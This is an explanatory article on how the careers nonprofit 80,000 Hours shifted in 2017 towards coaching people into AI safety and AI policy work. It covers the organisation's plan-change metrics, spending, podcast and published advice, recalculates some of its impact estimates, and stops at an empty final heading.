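# 80,000 Hours in 2017: the turn towards careers in AI safety and AI policy

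## What was 80,000 Hours, and why did it change course in 2017?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and to act on them. In its early years the organisation tried to reach as many promising graduates as it could. In 2017 it began to concentrate on placing fewer people in a short list of careers. Its largest focus that year was AI technical safety, which is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, without dangerous side effects.

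80,000 Hours began with a talk that Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill gave at Oxford in February 2011 on which careers have the highest impact. In an interview that the organisation recorded in June 2022, as he was stepping down as chief executive, Todd recalled that about 20 people came and perhaps six of them changed careers altogether. MacAskill's half argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Todd's half, which he says nobody remembered, covered research, policy and advocacy. The press took up earning to give, and for years afterwards many people thought it was all the organisation stood for.

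At the start, Todd and some colleagues also wanted an organisation that could give prominence to extinction risks, meaning risks that could end humanity, such as an engineered pandemic. (Todd's term was the slightly wider "existential risk".) They did not want this to be the first thing people heard about from Giving What We Can, the older sister project whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. So the concern that became prominent in 2017 was already several years old. 80,000 Hours was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, but ran itself for most purposes, according to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

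In June 2015, after an earlier rejection, 80,000 Hours joined Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that gives start-ups money and three months of intensive coaching. Because 80,000 Hours was a nonprofit, it received a $100,000 donation instead of the usual $120,000 investment, Todd explained in 80,000 Hours' *What's it like being a nonprofit in Y Combinator?* (2015). He learned to focus on one programme, grow it as far as it would go, and hire almost nobody until it plainly worked. The team suspended its one-on-one advice and concentrated on articles, which led to an online career guide of more than 20,000 words, first finished in May 2016. The guide covered choosing a problem to work on, earning to give, and building career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that help a person do more good later). 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that visitors to the site rose from about 149,000 in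 2014 to 834,000 in the first eleven months of 2016.

### Counting changed careers

Visitors were only a means, so the staff also counted "significant plan changes". *New definition of a significant plan change* requires someone to tell 80,000 Hours that it caused them to change the career they intend to pursue, and that they expect to do more good as a result. People filled in a survey, naming their old and new paths and describing what had led them to change. Leaving academia for politics counted, as did switching from maths to economics or deciding to give away another tenth of one's income. Feeling surer of an existing plan did not count, and neither did changing one's mind about which cause matters most while staying in the same job.

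A plan change was a person's report of what they intended to do. It was harder to work out what would have happened without the organisation's help (the counterfactual), and staff left that to a separate evaluation every year or two.

From October 2015 the staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to its size and expected impact. They meant a change rated 1 to be worth about as much as one Giving What We Can pledge, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. A change rated 10 counted ten times as much, and typically involved somebody entering a career the organisation favoured. Changes rated 0.1 could be slight. When the staff sampled 30 of them from 2016, ten were people taking corporate jobs to gain skills, with less evidence that they meant to work on the organisation's top problems later. The staff multiplied the number of changes at each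 rating by that rating and added the results to get the impact-adjusted total, which the organisation abbreviated as IASPC and used for its targets.

| Plan changes recorded, December to November | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated-0.1 | 90 | 793 | 728 |
| Rated-1 | 144 | 653 | 632 |
| Rated-10 | 11 | 19 | 50 |
| Impact-adjusted total | 263 | 922 | 1,205 |
| Share of the total from rated-10s | 42% | 21% | 41% |

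80,000 Hours published these counts at the end of 2017; the last row is calculated from the others. The problem was that although the impact-adjusted total more than tripled in 2016 (middle column), nearly all of the increase came from small changes. Changes rated 1 rose more than fourfold, while those rated 10 rose from 11 to 19. Few of the top changes involved AI. Staff sorted 32 of them from 2015 and 2016 by destination, and found that half were jobs at EA organisations and four involved AI safety or machine learning.

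At the time, 80,000 Hours called the slow growth of high-value career changes possibly worrying, but suggested that a delay could explain it. Big changes take years, so the top changes of 2016 reflected the much smaller audience of 2014, and perhaps a tenth of the changes rated 1 would later become larger ones. If that was right, some of the shortfall would correct itself.

### Three decisions

In December 2016 the staff gave priority to "upgrading", their word for moving already engaged readers into high-value careers. In the same plan they set a target of tripling the monthly impact-adjusted total again, from 150 to 450, to reach 2,000 over the year. They called this achievable but aggressive. The target worked against the priority on upgrading, because the obvious way to triple the total was to collect more plan changes rated 1.

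In that plan, the staff also chose workshops over one-on-one advice. Peter McIntyre, who led the in-person work, and his colleagues gave 48 four-hour workshops to more than 2,000 people in 2016. By the staff's figures, a workshop of 30 people led to about three impact-adjusted plan changes right away, and it would have taken about 24 hours of one-on-one conversations to get the same result. They therefore decided not to expand one-on-one advice, except possibly for people with very high potential who had already read the guide.

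By February 2017, 80,000 Hours had stopped its workshops and moved two full-time staff to coaching. It had found that it could recruit suitable people through an appeal in a specialist article. Its page on AI, which had about 3,000 readers a month, ended with an offer to help anyone who wanted to work in AI safety, and this brought in one or two strong candidates each month. 80,000 Hours reported that coaching them produced more impact-adjusted changes per hour than workshops did, and many more rated-10s. It gave no hourly figures, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The people coached were also hand-picked, while the workshops were for groups of students, which must explain much of the difference. This is a weak objection to the switch, because the purpose of the switch was to select people individually.

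In June the staff then dropped their target of 2,000 points and aimed instead for 40 rated-10 changes over the year. On average, about two years passed between a reader joining the newsletter and making a rated-10 change, so work begun in January was unlikely to produce one by December. Getting from 922 points to 2,000 through rated-10 changes alone would also have required more than a hundred extra, from a base of 19. The staff later conceded that they would have missed the original target, and that thinking more about the metric at the outset would have made them more effective for several months.

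They recorded 50 changes, but staff logged each one when they learned of it, which could be long after it happened. In two months they logged 11 and 13 changes after making a special effort to track people down, and they estimated that about seven would have been normal for each month. If both months fell within the reporting year, adjusting for this brings the total to about 40, which is on target and still double the year before. The time lag matters more. People who reported rated-10 changes in 2017 had typically started reading in 2015, and 69% of them had previously reported a rated-1 change, so some of the increase came from the introductory work that the organisation was now turning away from.

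During the year the staff also concluded that their top category covered cases of very different value, and they added ratings of 100 and 1000. This doubled the yearly total from about 1,200 to about 2,400. A single case rated 1000 accounts for most of that rise, and without it the total is about 1,500, a quarter more than on the old scale. The rescoring also changed how two Open Philanthropy forecasts turned out. In December 2016 the funder had estimated a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 points for 2017, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. The organisation reached neither mark on the old scale, but on the new one it passed the first and came out at about the second. The funder's investigator, Nick Beckstead, had already said that he would value the 10s somewhat more highly than the staff did, so the staff's judgement was not the only support for extending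 the scale.

### One month of the new method

80,000 Hours illustrated its coaching process with figures from September 2017, which it considered a typical month. The site had 162,640 visitors. About 2% of them, 3,042 people, spent at least five minutes reading about a particular problem or career. The organisation received 225 applications for coaching, or 7% of those readers. It placed 43 applicants in its top tier and coached 41 people. Each person wrote out their plans before a 30- to 60-minute call, in which the coach helped them narrow their options and offered introductions to specialists, job openings or sources of funding. The staff expected these 41 people to make about four changes rated 10 within six months and about eight within eighteen.

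The organisation spent $65,000 that month. Divided by eight, this comes to $8,125, or about $8,100 per expected rated-10 change.

The sequence slightly oversimplifies how visitors become coached applicants. Only 48% of the top-tier applicants whom the staff traced over the year came through appeals on the website, and another 23% came through EA conferences. Many applicants therefore never passed through the earlier stages in the way the sequence's percentages suggest.

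The staff thought $8,100 was an overestimate, since the $65,000 also paid for smaller plan changes and for articles and training that would produce results later. There are also reasons to think it was too low. The staff based their expectation of four changes within six months on conversion rates from earlier in the year, but the figure of eight within eighteen months was necessarily a rough estimate, because coaching had resumed only in February and nobody had yet gone eighteen months since a session under the new system. Using the six-month figure, the cost per change is nearly $16,000. Dividing the whole year's spending by the 50 changes recorded gives about $15,000. Neither figure includes the value of what the staff might have done in other jobs. When 80,000 Hours included that value, its own estimate rose from $8,100 to $42,000.

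### People and money

The team grew slowly. Brenton Mayer, a doctor who had co-founded Effective Altruism Australia, joined in February as the second coach. Peter Hartree, a former lead engineer, returned to nearly full-time work. Niel Bowerman, who had been on the team in 2013, came back from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to specialise in AI policy. Jesse Avshalomov, hired in 2016 to lead on growth, left because the role did not suit his skills and interests. By April everyone had a visa for the San Francisco Bay Area, where the team had decided to settle.

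Spending rose from about $406,000 in 2016 to $767,000 in 2017, mostly because of higher salaries, the move, and extra staff and freelancers. Income rose from $388,000 to just under $2m. About half of that came from Open Philanthropy, in a first grant of $1,125,000 for hiring, marketing and a pay rise of about 30%. Open Philanthropy found some of the organisation's documents "salesy" and thought they understated how far the rest of the EA community had brought about the changes they described, or would have done so a little later. It was also concerned that many of the biggest successes seemed to have come from networking, which is hard to scale. It still judged the work likely to be valuable and cost-effective.

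80,000 Hours left much of the money unspent. The larger of its two budgets allowed for four new full-time staff and about $184,000 of marketing. It made only one full-time hire, towards the end of the year, and had spent under $20,000 on marketing by the end of November. It expected to finish 2017 with about $1.35m, or fifteen months of running costs.

80,000 Hours also wrote that its cost per impact-adjusted point had stayed flat. This is true on the new scale, where the cost was roughly $340 in 2016 and $320 in 2017. On the scale used at the start of the year, the cost rose from about $440 to about $640.

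The staff listed their failure to diversify among the year's mistakes. The full-time core team had grown from three people in 2014 to seven in 2017, and all were white men both times. The staff had first raised the problem in their 2014 review and had since tried several changes, including judging candidates on trial work instead of interviews and setting salaries by formula. The nine freelancers were a more mixed group, and about half were women. For 2018, the staff made it a top priority to hire at least one person from an underrepresented group, and said they would put up to 5–10% of their resources into the effort.

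### What Todd thought five years later

At the end of 2017, the staff expected their audience to keep growing, as it had by 80% a year for two years, but the growth stopped. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in 2022, Todd said that traffic had reached 1.6 million in 2017 and did not pass that figure until 2020.

He blamed this on a loss of focus. He thought it was reasonable to restart the coaching or to launch the podcast, which began in 2017, and that either would have gone well with the articles. But the organisation did both, then added a headhunting service and a job board. In December 2017 the staff knew of nobody who had clearly changed jobs because of the job board, and they did not intend to invest more in it, yet Hartree later made it his main work. Headhunting had looked perhaps twice as good as coaching. By 2022, Todd's rule was that a new programme should look about three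 times as good before anyone starts it, because early estimates tend to shrink and never include the harm done by distraction.

Todd was not a neutral judge of this, because writing was the part of the job he liked best and the stalled traffic had hurt his morale. He also noted, in 2017's favour, that it was still the organisation's best year for plan changes in the most recent evaluation he had seen.

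Todd had fewer doubts about California. The team had gone there to be near the centre of things and to recruit from a larger pool, but in two years it hired one American, while seriously considering several people in Britain. Its ties to Silicon Valley weakened after it finished Y Combinator. Todd missed his friends outside EA and was much less happy. When the organisation was close to signing a five-year office lease in San Francisco, a colleague asked whether they should stay at all, and they moved to London. Todd thought that spending one to three months a year in the Bay Area would have brought many of the same benefits with almost none of the drawbacks.

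## Which careers did it promote, and what did the podcast add?

In 2017, 80,000 Hours wrote its first explicit list of "priority paths", types of career that it especially wanted more people to enter and that people usually don't consider. It based the list on a survey of leaders in the EA community, its own analysis of what was holding up progress on the problems it ranked highest, and its judgement about which paths it could most easily help people enter.

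The survey and the judgement about access both favour careers in or near the movement. A movement's leaders probably think well of jobs within it, and an adviser can most easily place people with employers it already knows. The staff also spent only about 5% of their time on research that year, and most of that research covered the details of each path, such as how to enter it and who would suit it.

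The organisation had previously given less attention to several of the careers on the list. These included AI safety policy and strategy, which cover how governments, companies and others should handle advanced AI and research on which approaches would help. The staff also added expertise on China, policy and research on biorisk (the danger of catastrophic pandemics, including engineered ones), and work on the psychology of decision-making. They had barely developed some of these recommendations. At the end of the year, they still wanted to find out the best options for a China expert or someone entering biorisk.

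80,000 Hours narrowed its focus but did not limit it to AI. It continued to promote jobs at effective altruist nonprofits, and planned to keep them as a key focus in 2018 alongside AI technical safety. It still counted moves into earning to give among the year's main successes.

The staff thought that promoting "AI policy and strategy" as a career option had helped to cause a significant shift in what the community worked on, as promoting earning to give had done earlier. They gave no figures. They also thought such promotion was risky, because readers tended to give too much weight to whatever 80,000 Hours suggested and too little to their own aptitudes or to options nobody had listed. They especially worried about steering people into fields as competitive as AI safety research, where they might burn out or become discouraged.

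### Advice for readers drawn to AI

Many of these readers began with *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017) by Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research. The offer of help at the end of this page had brought in the first coaching candidates. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on the problem, and wrote that technical research had surplus funding but too few researchers. He recommended technical research to anyone who could finish a PhD at a top-20 department in computer science or a similar subject. Others could study strategy and policy, take operational and support jobs, or help publicise the problem.

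For the technical route, 80,000 Hours was still using a reading list by Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who was at the AI company DeepMind by 2017. In *AI safety syllabus*, Leike (2016) advised students to take mathematics and computer science and to choose the harder courses. They should choose a thesis supervisor who had time for them over a famous one, and work on something the supervisor found interesting, because students who pursue their own ideas at that stage usually get little supervision. Ideally, they would publish a paper at an international conference before finishing a master's degree, even if this delayed them. Leike suggested that they then do a PhD in machine learning or a related field, building expertise first and turning to safety in the last year or two.

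On that timetable, a British student who started university in 2017 would have turned to AI safety between 2023 and 2025. This is slow for a problem 80,000 Hours considered urgent, although the typical person it coached into the field already had a quantitative degree.

In 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*, Richard Batty (2017), who helped found the organisation, called machine learning one of the best doctorates for people with a quantitative background who want to do good. He wrote that universities admit students almost entirely on evidence that they can do research, so applicants needed a completed paper and letters from known researchers more than perfect grades. He listed ways for readers to test their suitability, roughly from quickest to slowest: talking to a few PhD students, taking an online course, entering competitions, trying to reproduce the results of published papers,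 and then doing a summer internship or a master's degree.

Batty put the median pay of a machine learning engineer at $150,000, but he suggested earning to give only as a temporary or back-up option, since he expected direct work to do more good. He warned that the PhD meant four to six years on low pay and was notoriously hard on mental health, and that the field was crowded. About 700 people had signed up for an introductory course at MIT, so many that the teachers deliberately weeded some out. The page carried the label "shallow investigation", and Batty had relied mainly on conversations with several people who had done such PhDs and on a professor's online guide. That is thin support for advice about how to spend five years, although a reader who followed his tests in order could find out without committing much that the advice did not suit them.

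People who preferred policy had a longer manual, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished issues that society already faced, such as liability for driverless cars, from those that would arise mainly with far more advanced systems. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the more advanced systems, and thought a newcomer could add most there. He described four kinds of work: research, jobs inside government and industry, advocacy, and recruiting other people. He favoured research for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate or carry out.

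Brundage advised readers to learn one discipline deeply and several others a little, and to read roughly three AI papers a week until they could keep up in casual conversation with AI researchers. Since much of the analysis was unpublished, he also told them to go to conferences and get to know people. He recommended taking a job in or near government to learn how decisions get made. He warned that careless work could do harm. For example, promoting AI as a source of strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation could make an arms race more likely.

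Carrick Flynn, who had commented on drafts of the guide, was less encouraging. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he argued that much concrete policy work had to wait until researchers had answered more basic strategic questions. He thought that until then, a large majority of interested people would struggle to contribute directly, even if they were extremely talented. He advised them to build their abilities and try to reach influential positions. Brundage would have agreed with much of this, as he expected that putting long-term policies into practice would not become especially critical for years. But a reader who knew only that the field was short of people could easily have missed this point.

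### A specialist in AI policy

80,000 Hours also wanted a dedicated AI policy specialist, and gave the job to Niel Bowerman. His task was to find the most pressing gaps in the field and people to fill them. Todd recalled in the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours that Bowerman had advised the president of the Maldives on climate change and set up a think tank while still a graduate student.

The staff treated the position as an experiment in how to grow. If it worked, two or three general coaches could help people choose a career path, then pass them to a specialist in that path. 80,000 Hours compared these specialists to a foundation's grantmakers, except that they would allocate people instead of money.

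In December it was still too early to judge the experiment. Bowerman later joined Peter McIntyre in the headhunting team, so the role did move towards filling particular jobs. Bowerman also wrote 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, for which he spoke to three senior US government officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers, among others. The organisation now recommends that American readers start with it instead of Brundage's guide.

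### The correction on career capital

Some of 80,000 Hours' keenest readers were going into consulting, software engineering or tech start-ups instead. They thought this followed the career guide's advice to build career capital early. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best first jobs for anyone focused on its top problems. It wanted most such people to enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school.

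The staff based their correction on the distinction between flexible career capital, which is useful in many careers, and narrow career capital, which is useful in only a few. Two years at a consultancy provide the flexible kind, which is valuable to people who have little idea what they want to do. Someone who has already settled on AI safety usually gains more from a machine learning degree or a junior job in the field. The staff added that people can build career capital in jobs that do good immediately. They also thought that some priority paths needed people so urgently that a recruit now was worth considerably more than the same recruit a few years later, which made the delay from long preparation a greater drawback.

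The staff classed this as a misunderstanding by readers, which is a little unfair because the organisation had put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its own career ranking. Its online career quiz still recommended them highly in December. The staff admitted that they had put too much emphasis on flexibility. They had changed the ranking and planned to publish a clarifying article in January and rewrite the guide's main article on the subject later in 2018.

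The new position still allowed for preparation. Brundage told people without clear credentials in long-term AI issues that they might do well to spend a few years gaining knowledge and experience, and he recommended a strategy job at a large technology firm even if it didn't involve AI at first. Whether such a job was a detour or a sensible first step therefore depended on what the reader meant to do next.

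80,000 Hours had seen readers similarly oversimplify its views on earning to give and on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. These experiences made the staff keener on personal conversations and long formats, which by then included their own podcast, than on short articles that people could easily share.

### The podcast

The 80,000 Hours Podcast began in the first week of June 2017, the same month Brundage's guide and Batty's review appeared. In the first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), Wiblin interviewed Brundage for about 55 minutes, asking questions he still had after reading the guide.

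Brundage was most concerned with how to get AI developers to use safety methods once somebody had invented them. Companies or countries that are racing each other have a reason to skimp on safety. As an example of the kind of proposal he wanted to see, he suggested giving developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, though he said he had not fully worked this out. He also wanted governments to employ people who understood AI, but feared that governments might make a race worse if they took the lead too soon. He thought that in AI policy, as in technical safety a few years before, people had a decent idea of what they wanted to avoid but no plan concrete enough to act on.

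The conversation suggests that the field had fewer vacancies than the episode's title implies. Wiblin said that he fairly often met very able people who wanted to do this work but could find few organisations to apply to. When he asked whether there was a vacancy that Brundage wished someone would fill, Brundage named one, for a policy researcher at DeepMind. The field lacked worked-out ideas, and people who could produce them without waiting for an employer to define the job. Brundage expected the jobs to follow, as they had in technical safety. He thought the fear of finding no work had deterred some graduate students from technical safety about three years earlier.

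Brundage advised listeners to look widely for jobs and to work in adjacent areas. He suggested an American Association for the Advancement of Science fellowship that places people with technical backgrounds in Congress and federal agencies. He did not think newcomers needed any particular level of technical knowledge, because someone who could summarise the research on surveillance, for example, would already be useful. His own institute had or expected students taking degrees in subjects from machine learning to zoology. He leaned towards working on AI directly over more general efforts to improve government or forecasting, but told listeners to treat this view with caution because he wanted help with the problems he was working on.

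By the end of November 80,000 Hours had released 15 podcast episodes, ten of them on its top priority paths. Wiblin interviewed Dario Amodei about technical AI safety. Amodei was then at OpenAI and was the lead author of a well-known paper on practical problems in the field. Batty sent readers to that interview for advice on learning machine learning by reproducing published results. Two more episodes covered biosecurity, with guests Beth Cameron and Howie Lempel, who later became the organisation's chief executive. The staff used them to compare the main careers in preventing pandemics, for which they had much less written guidance than for AI. These interviews therefore helped the staff learn about a career as well as promote it, though they estimated that about 80% of the effort behind their podcasts and articles went into communication.

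The podcast also let 80,000 Hours revisit old advice. In the 23rd episode, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (March 2018), Leike explained much of what he had put in his syllabus.

Like articles, podcast episodes encouraged people to apply for coaching. In the notes to the Brundage interview, 80,000 Hours invited listeners to apply for personal coaching on working in AI strategy. Most of the year's articles and podcasts on priority paths included a similar invitation, but 80,000 Hours counted the applications from all of them together, so its figures don't show how many came from the podcast.

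### From careers to AI

The podcast could have started much sooner, as Peter Hartree offered to help launch one and handle the audio when he joined in about 2013, but the organisation turned him down. In the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said that this could have been a mistake, and Wiblin thought it probably was. An earlier start would have given the show years to gather subscribers before podcasts became mainstream. It would also have helped to share the community's best current thinking. Both men were bothered that these ideas stayed in private conversations for years before anyone wrote them up, and interviewing somebody for two hours is far easier than writing a considered article on everything they believe.

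Todd was less sure than Wiblin because he worried about running too many programmes. He also pointed out that a podcast serves a different purpose from a career guide. The people writing the guide have to agree on what the organisation recommends, whereas podcast listeners hear what various interviewees think and make up their own minds.

The show has since shifted from careers in general towards AI. In 2026 80,000 Hours advertises it as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". Of seven episodes released in April and May, six were wholly or partly about AI, and the other was a compilation on global health. Further down the show's page, 80,000 Hours has kept an older description of it as in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems and how to use a career to solve them.

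The list of careers has changed less. The 80,000 Hours website now lists eight AI-focused paths and eight others, including pandemic prevention, operations management and earning to give. 80,000 Hours added expertise on China as a separate path in 2017 and now includes it under AI.

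## Who changed careers, and how much was that worth?

80,000 Hours mostly described the people who changed careers in 2017 by type rather than individually. It said that more than half of those in AI technical safety, its largest focus, had similar stories. They were in their early or middle twenties, had a quantitative degree, and knew of effective altruism but were not active in it. They found the organisation's pages on AI safety more concrete about next steps than anything else they had read, and applied for coaching. The coach discussed how well the work would suit them, gave them further reading such as Leike's syllabus, and introduced them to mentors such as David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Montreal.

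By December, 80,000 Hours had led more than 15 people to pursue technical safety research through graduate school, often in leading labs. One had published a paper on AI safety, and three more were working on papers.

Five people moved towards AI policy and strategy. Two already worked in government and now planned to concentrate on AI safety. The other three were at top universities and had begun working with leading figures in the field, such as the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Nine people took jobs at effective altruist organisations. Three were already closely involved in the movement, and 80,000 Hours had only told them about a suitable vacancy. Four people switched to earning to give, three through tech start-ups and one through quantitative trading.

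Because so many of these people were starting research degrees, a smaller share had started work on the problems they had chosen. The staff estimated that 40% of the 2017 group were already having an impact, compared with 72% in 2016. Another 30% had passed a milestone, such as entering graduate school. The remaining 30% had changed their plans but not reached a milestone, and most of them were waiting for an offer after applying for a degree. These percentages suggest that the number of people already having an impact probably still rose, from about 14 of the 19 people whose changes were rated 10 in 2016 to about 20 of the 50 in 2017.

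### The published cases

80,000 Hours kept most of its case studies confidential and offered the details only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Everyone else had only a few published examples. In its 2016 review, 80,000 Hours described five people by name and said it did not have permission to share many of the best cases.

One of the five, Michael Page, was a lawyer on track to become a partner, and gave most of his income to charity. After reading an article by 80,000 Hours on the movement's shortage of people, he left the law and became head of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought that without 80,000 Hours there was a 75% chance he would still be earning to give, and a 50% chance he would be in five years. If that chance fell evenly over the five years, he gained about three years of direct work in that time. He later advised the AI company OpenAI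 on policy. In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) reported a lower estimate from Page, who now thought he had entered direct work two years earlier than he otherwise would have.

Frances Ding was closer to the typical recruit of 2017. She was studying biology and computer science at Harvard and mostly expected to go to medical school. She read the website's articles on AI safety, and in April 2016 received coaching and attended a workshop at a conference in Boston. By December a machine learning programme at Cambridge had accepted her, but she did not know whether she would get funding. The staff thought she was unlikely to have chosen AI safety without them, though other people's ideas about effective altruism might have led her to change her plans in some other way. Most of the value of her decision depended on research she had not yet started.

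The 2018 review also includes Cullen, a Harvard law student coached in 2017, who had expected to go into environmental or prison law, or to earn to give as a corporate lawyer. Peter McIntyre suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and later a job at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Cullen and the staff both thought this would have been quite unlikely without this help. The case is a good example of the new coaching working as intended, but 80,000 Hours chose its examples from the most successful changes, so they are weak evidence about the average one.

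### Donor dollars

The staff estimated the value of plan changes in "donor dollars". The value of a plan change was the amount of extra money that, if given to the best alternative open to 80,000 Hours' donors, would have made up for the person never changing careers.

The estimate has to allow for four things, all of which apply to Page. He might have left the law anyway (the counterfactual). As a lawyer he would have given away hundreds of thousands of dollars a year (the opportunity cost). Any work he does later is worth less than the same work now (delay), and he might not stay in his new career (drop-out). For their most valuable cases, the staff relied heavily on a survey in which about 30 leaders in the movement put a price on extra staff. They usually also asked at least two outsiders for estimates.

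Donor dollars can change in value even when a person's work does not. If the movement has plenty of money, an extra dollar does less good, so the same career becomes worth more donor dollars. 80,000 Hours warned that its figures would be useful only to readers who broadly agreed with it about which problems mattered and how badly they needed people. It gave these figures for the ten most valuable plan changes in its history:

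| Person | Best guess | 80% range | Share "realised" | First recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | $0.7m to $60m | 38% | 2016 |
| 2 | $3m | −$0.3m to $20m | 10% | 2014 |
| 3 | $2.5m | $0 to $10m | 2% | 2014 |
| 4 | $2m | $0.1m to $20m | 33% | 2016 |
| 5 | $2m | $0.2m to $10m | 25% | 2014 |
| 6 | $1.6m | $0.5m to $4m | 2% | 2014 |
| 7 | $1.1m | $0.2m to $8m | 9% | 2015 |
| 8 | $1m | $0 to $10m | 0% | 2016 |
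| 9 | $1m | $0 to $10m | 10% | 2016 |
| 10 | $1m | −$0.2m to $5m | 100% | 2014 |
| Total | $35.2m | | 29% | |

One person accounts for more than half of the $35.2m. If that person's value were at the bottom of their range, the total would be $15.9m. For five of the ten, the range includes zero or a loss.

The staff called value "realised" once a person had contributed work or money to a top problem, whether or not the contribution succeeded. They counted Person 10's value as fully realised, for example, but thought the change might have done $200,000 worth of harm. The realised share was 29% overall, and 18% without the first person.

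All ten cases date from before 2017, so the top-ten total can't show whether the new coaching worked, although the staff raised their estimates for three of the ten during the year.

80,000 Hours added to the value of the top ten changes $9m for 90 others rated 10, at about $100,000 each, and $10.5m for 1,500 rated 1, at an average of $7,000 estimated from a random sample of ten. Changes rated 0.1 added about $1.1m. The total was $55.8m, 29 times the $1.9m that the organisation had spent since it began. Including the value of other work the staff could have done in that time raised the cost to $5.8m and lowered the ratio to 9.6. 80,000 Hours left out changes it had not recorded, later results of past work, and people who had made worse decisions because of the advice.

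In one of its rougher methods, 80,000 Hours counted only the 318 people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and said they probably would not have done so otherwise. Giving What We Can had estimated that each pledge was worth $60,000 in extra donations. Even at $20,000 each, the pledges were worth $6.4m, slightly more than the full cost of running 80,000 Hours. This is the firmest of the estimates, because it doesn't require putting a dollar value on anyone's career.

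The staff separately valued the changes first recorded in 2017, leaving out one that came from networking. They valued the other 49 changes rated 10 at an average of about $110,000 each, or about $5.4m in total. The year's 632 changes rated 1 add $4.4m at $7,000 each. The combined value is about 2.4 times the year's full cost of $4.1m, well below the ratio of 9.6 for the organisation's whole history. But much of the year's spending was meant to produce results later, and the staff expected the value of recent changes to rise as they learned more.

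### Rechecking the growth figures

The impact-adjusted total doubled on the extended scale, from 1,192 points to 2,405, only because staff re-rated one person from 100 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours confirmed in its 2018 review that in such cases it added the difference, here 900 points, to the year of the re-rating. Without those points, the total would have grown by 26%, compared with 31% on the old scale.

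The staff valued this person at $20m in 2017, and thought they would have valued the same person at about $3m a year earlier. The revised estimate may be correct, but it does not show that the organisation changed more careers in 2017.

80,000 Hours also reported that its value per dollar of total cost had risen from 5.2 at the end of 2016 to 9.3 in November 2017. The first figure is wrong because the staff divided $21.5m of value by $4,093,747, which their cost table lists as the cost of 2017 alone. The costs up to the end of 2016 were $958,259 plus $758,674, or $1,716,933. Dividing by this total gives 12.5, so value per dollar fell.

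The fall, however, comes largely from how the staff priced their own time. They valued a year of one person's work at $25,000 up to 2015, $86,000 in 2016 and $528,000 in 2017. They valued the plan changes at 2017 prices throughout, which makes the earlier years look cheap for what they achieved. The ratio rises if staff time is left out, or if every year of it is priced at the 2017 rate:

| Costs included | End of 2016 | November 2017 |
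|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| As published, with the 2016 error corrected | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Spending only | 18.8 | 28.2 |
| Spending, plus all staff time at the 2017 rate | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because it values both costs and benefits at 2017 prices. Even in that row, nearly all of the improvement comes from the person re-rated to 1000. If that person is instead valued at $1.6m, the average for changes rated 100, the November 2017 ratio falls from 4.4 to 2.9, hardly more than the year before. 80,000 Hours had also concluded that the ratio was flat without this person, and that conclusion still holds despite the error in its calculation. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' list of its errors, does not include this one.

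### The next-best candidate

*80,000 Hours annual review released* (Todd, 2017) announced the review on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, on 27 December. Five days later a reader, Jan Kulveit, asked what the staff were comparing the most valuable career changes with. He wrote that if someone didn't take a job at a central effective altruist organisation, somebody else would usually do similar work there. Because people compete for these jobs, he thought 80,000 Hours should count only how much better its candidate was than the next best.

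The researcher Carl Shulman replied with a link to an article in which 80,000 Hours had retracted its earlier views on replaceability. Kulveit knew that the organisation had first thought replaceability often made a person's impact negligible, and later that its effect was very uncertain. He replied that uncertainty was no reason to drop replaceability from the model. He also thought the effect was less uncertain for these employers, because his impression was that they usually had several good candidates.

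Todd answered on 7 January that the staff subtracted the impact the person would have had otherwise, and allowed for the chance that others in the community would soon have caused the same change. He thought the first adjustment was usually small. It removes half of the new job's value if that job has twice the impact of the old one, but only a tenth if it has ten times the impact.

This covers the recruit's next-best job, but Kulveit had asked about the employer's next-best candidate. Todd answered that the organisations were so short of talent that an extra person made a large difference even after allowing for replaceability. He cited the same survey that the staff had used to estimate the value of their top plan changes. The survey was relevant because an employer with a good second choice should not be willing to pay much for the first, but the employers were guessing at hypothetical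 sums. Later in 2018, the staff decided that they should have been more sceptical of the survey's results on the value of recent hires. They had given too little thought to the time senior staff spend recruiting and managing new people, as 80,000 Hours explained afterwards.

Kulveit's adjustment would also have been incomplete by itself, because the runner-up may do something nearly as useful elsewhere. A full estimate would subtract what the runner-up would have achieved in the job and add what they achieve instead. Todd did not explain how the staff handled either amount.

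The problem also arises when several groups help the same person. In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) gave the example of one group that spends 49 hours helping someone change careers and a second that spends one hour. If the change needed both, each group can claim its full value, because it would not have happened without that group's help. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither can claim any of the value. The staff knew this was unsatisfactory but had not found a better way to share the credit.

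### Later evaluations

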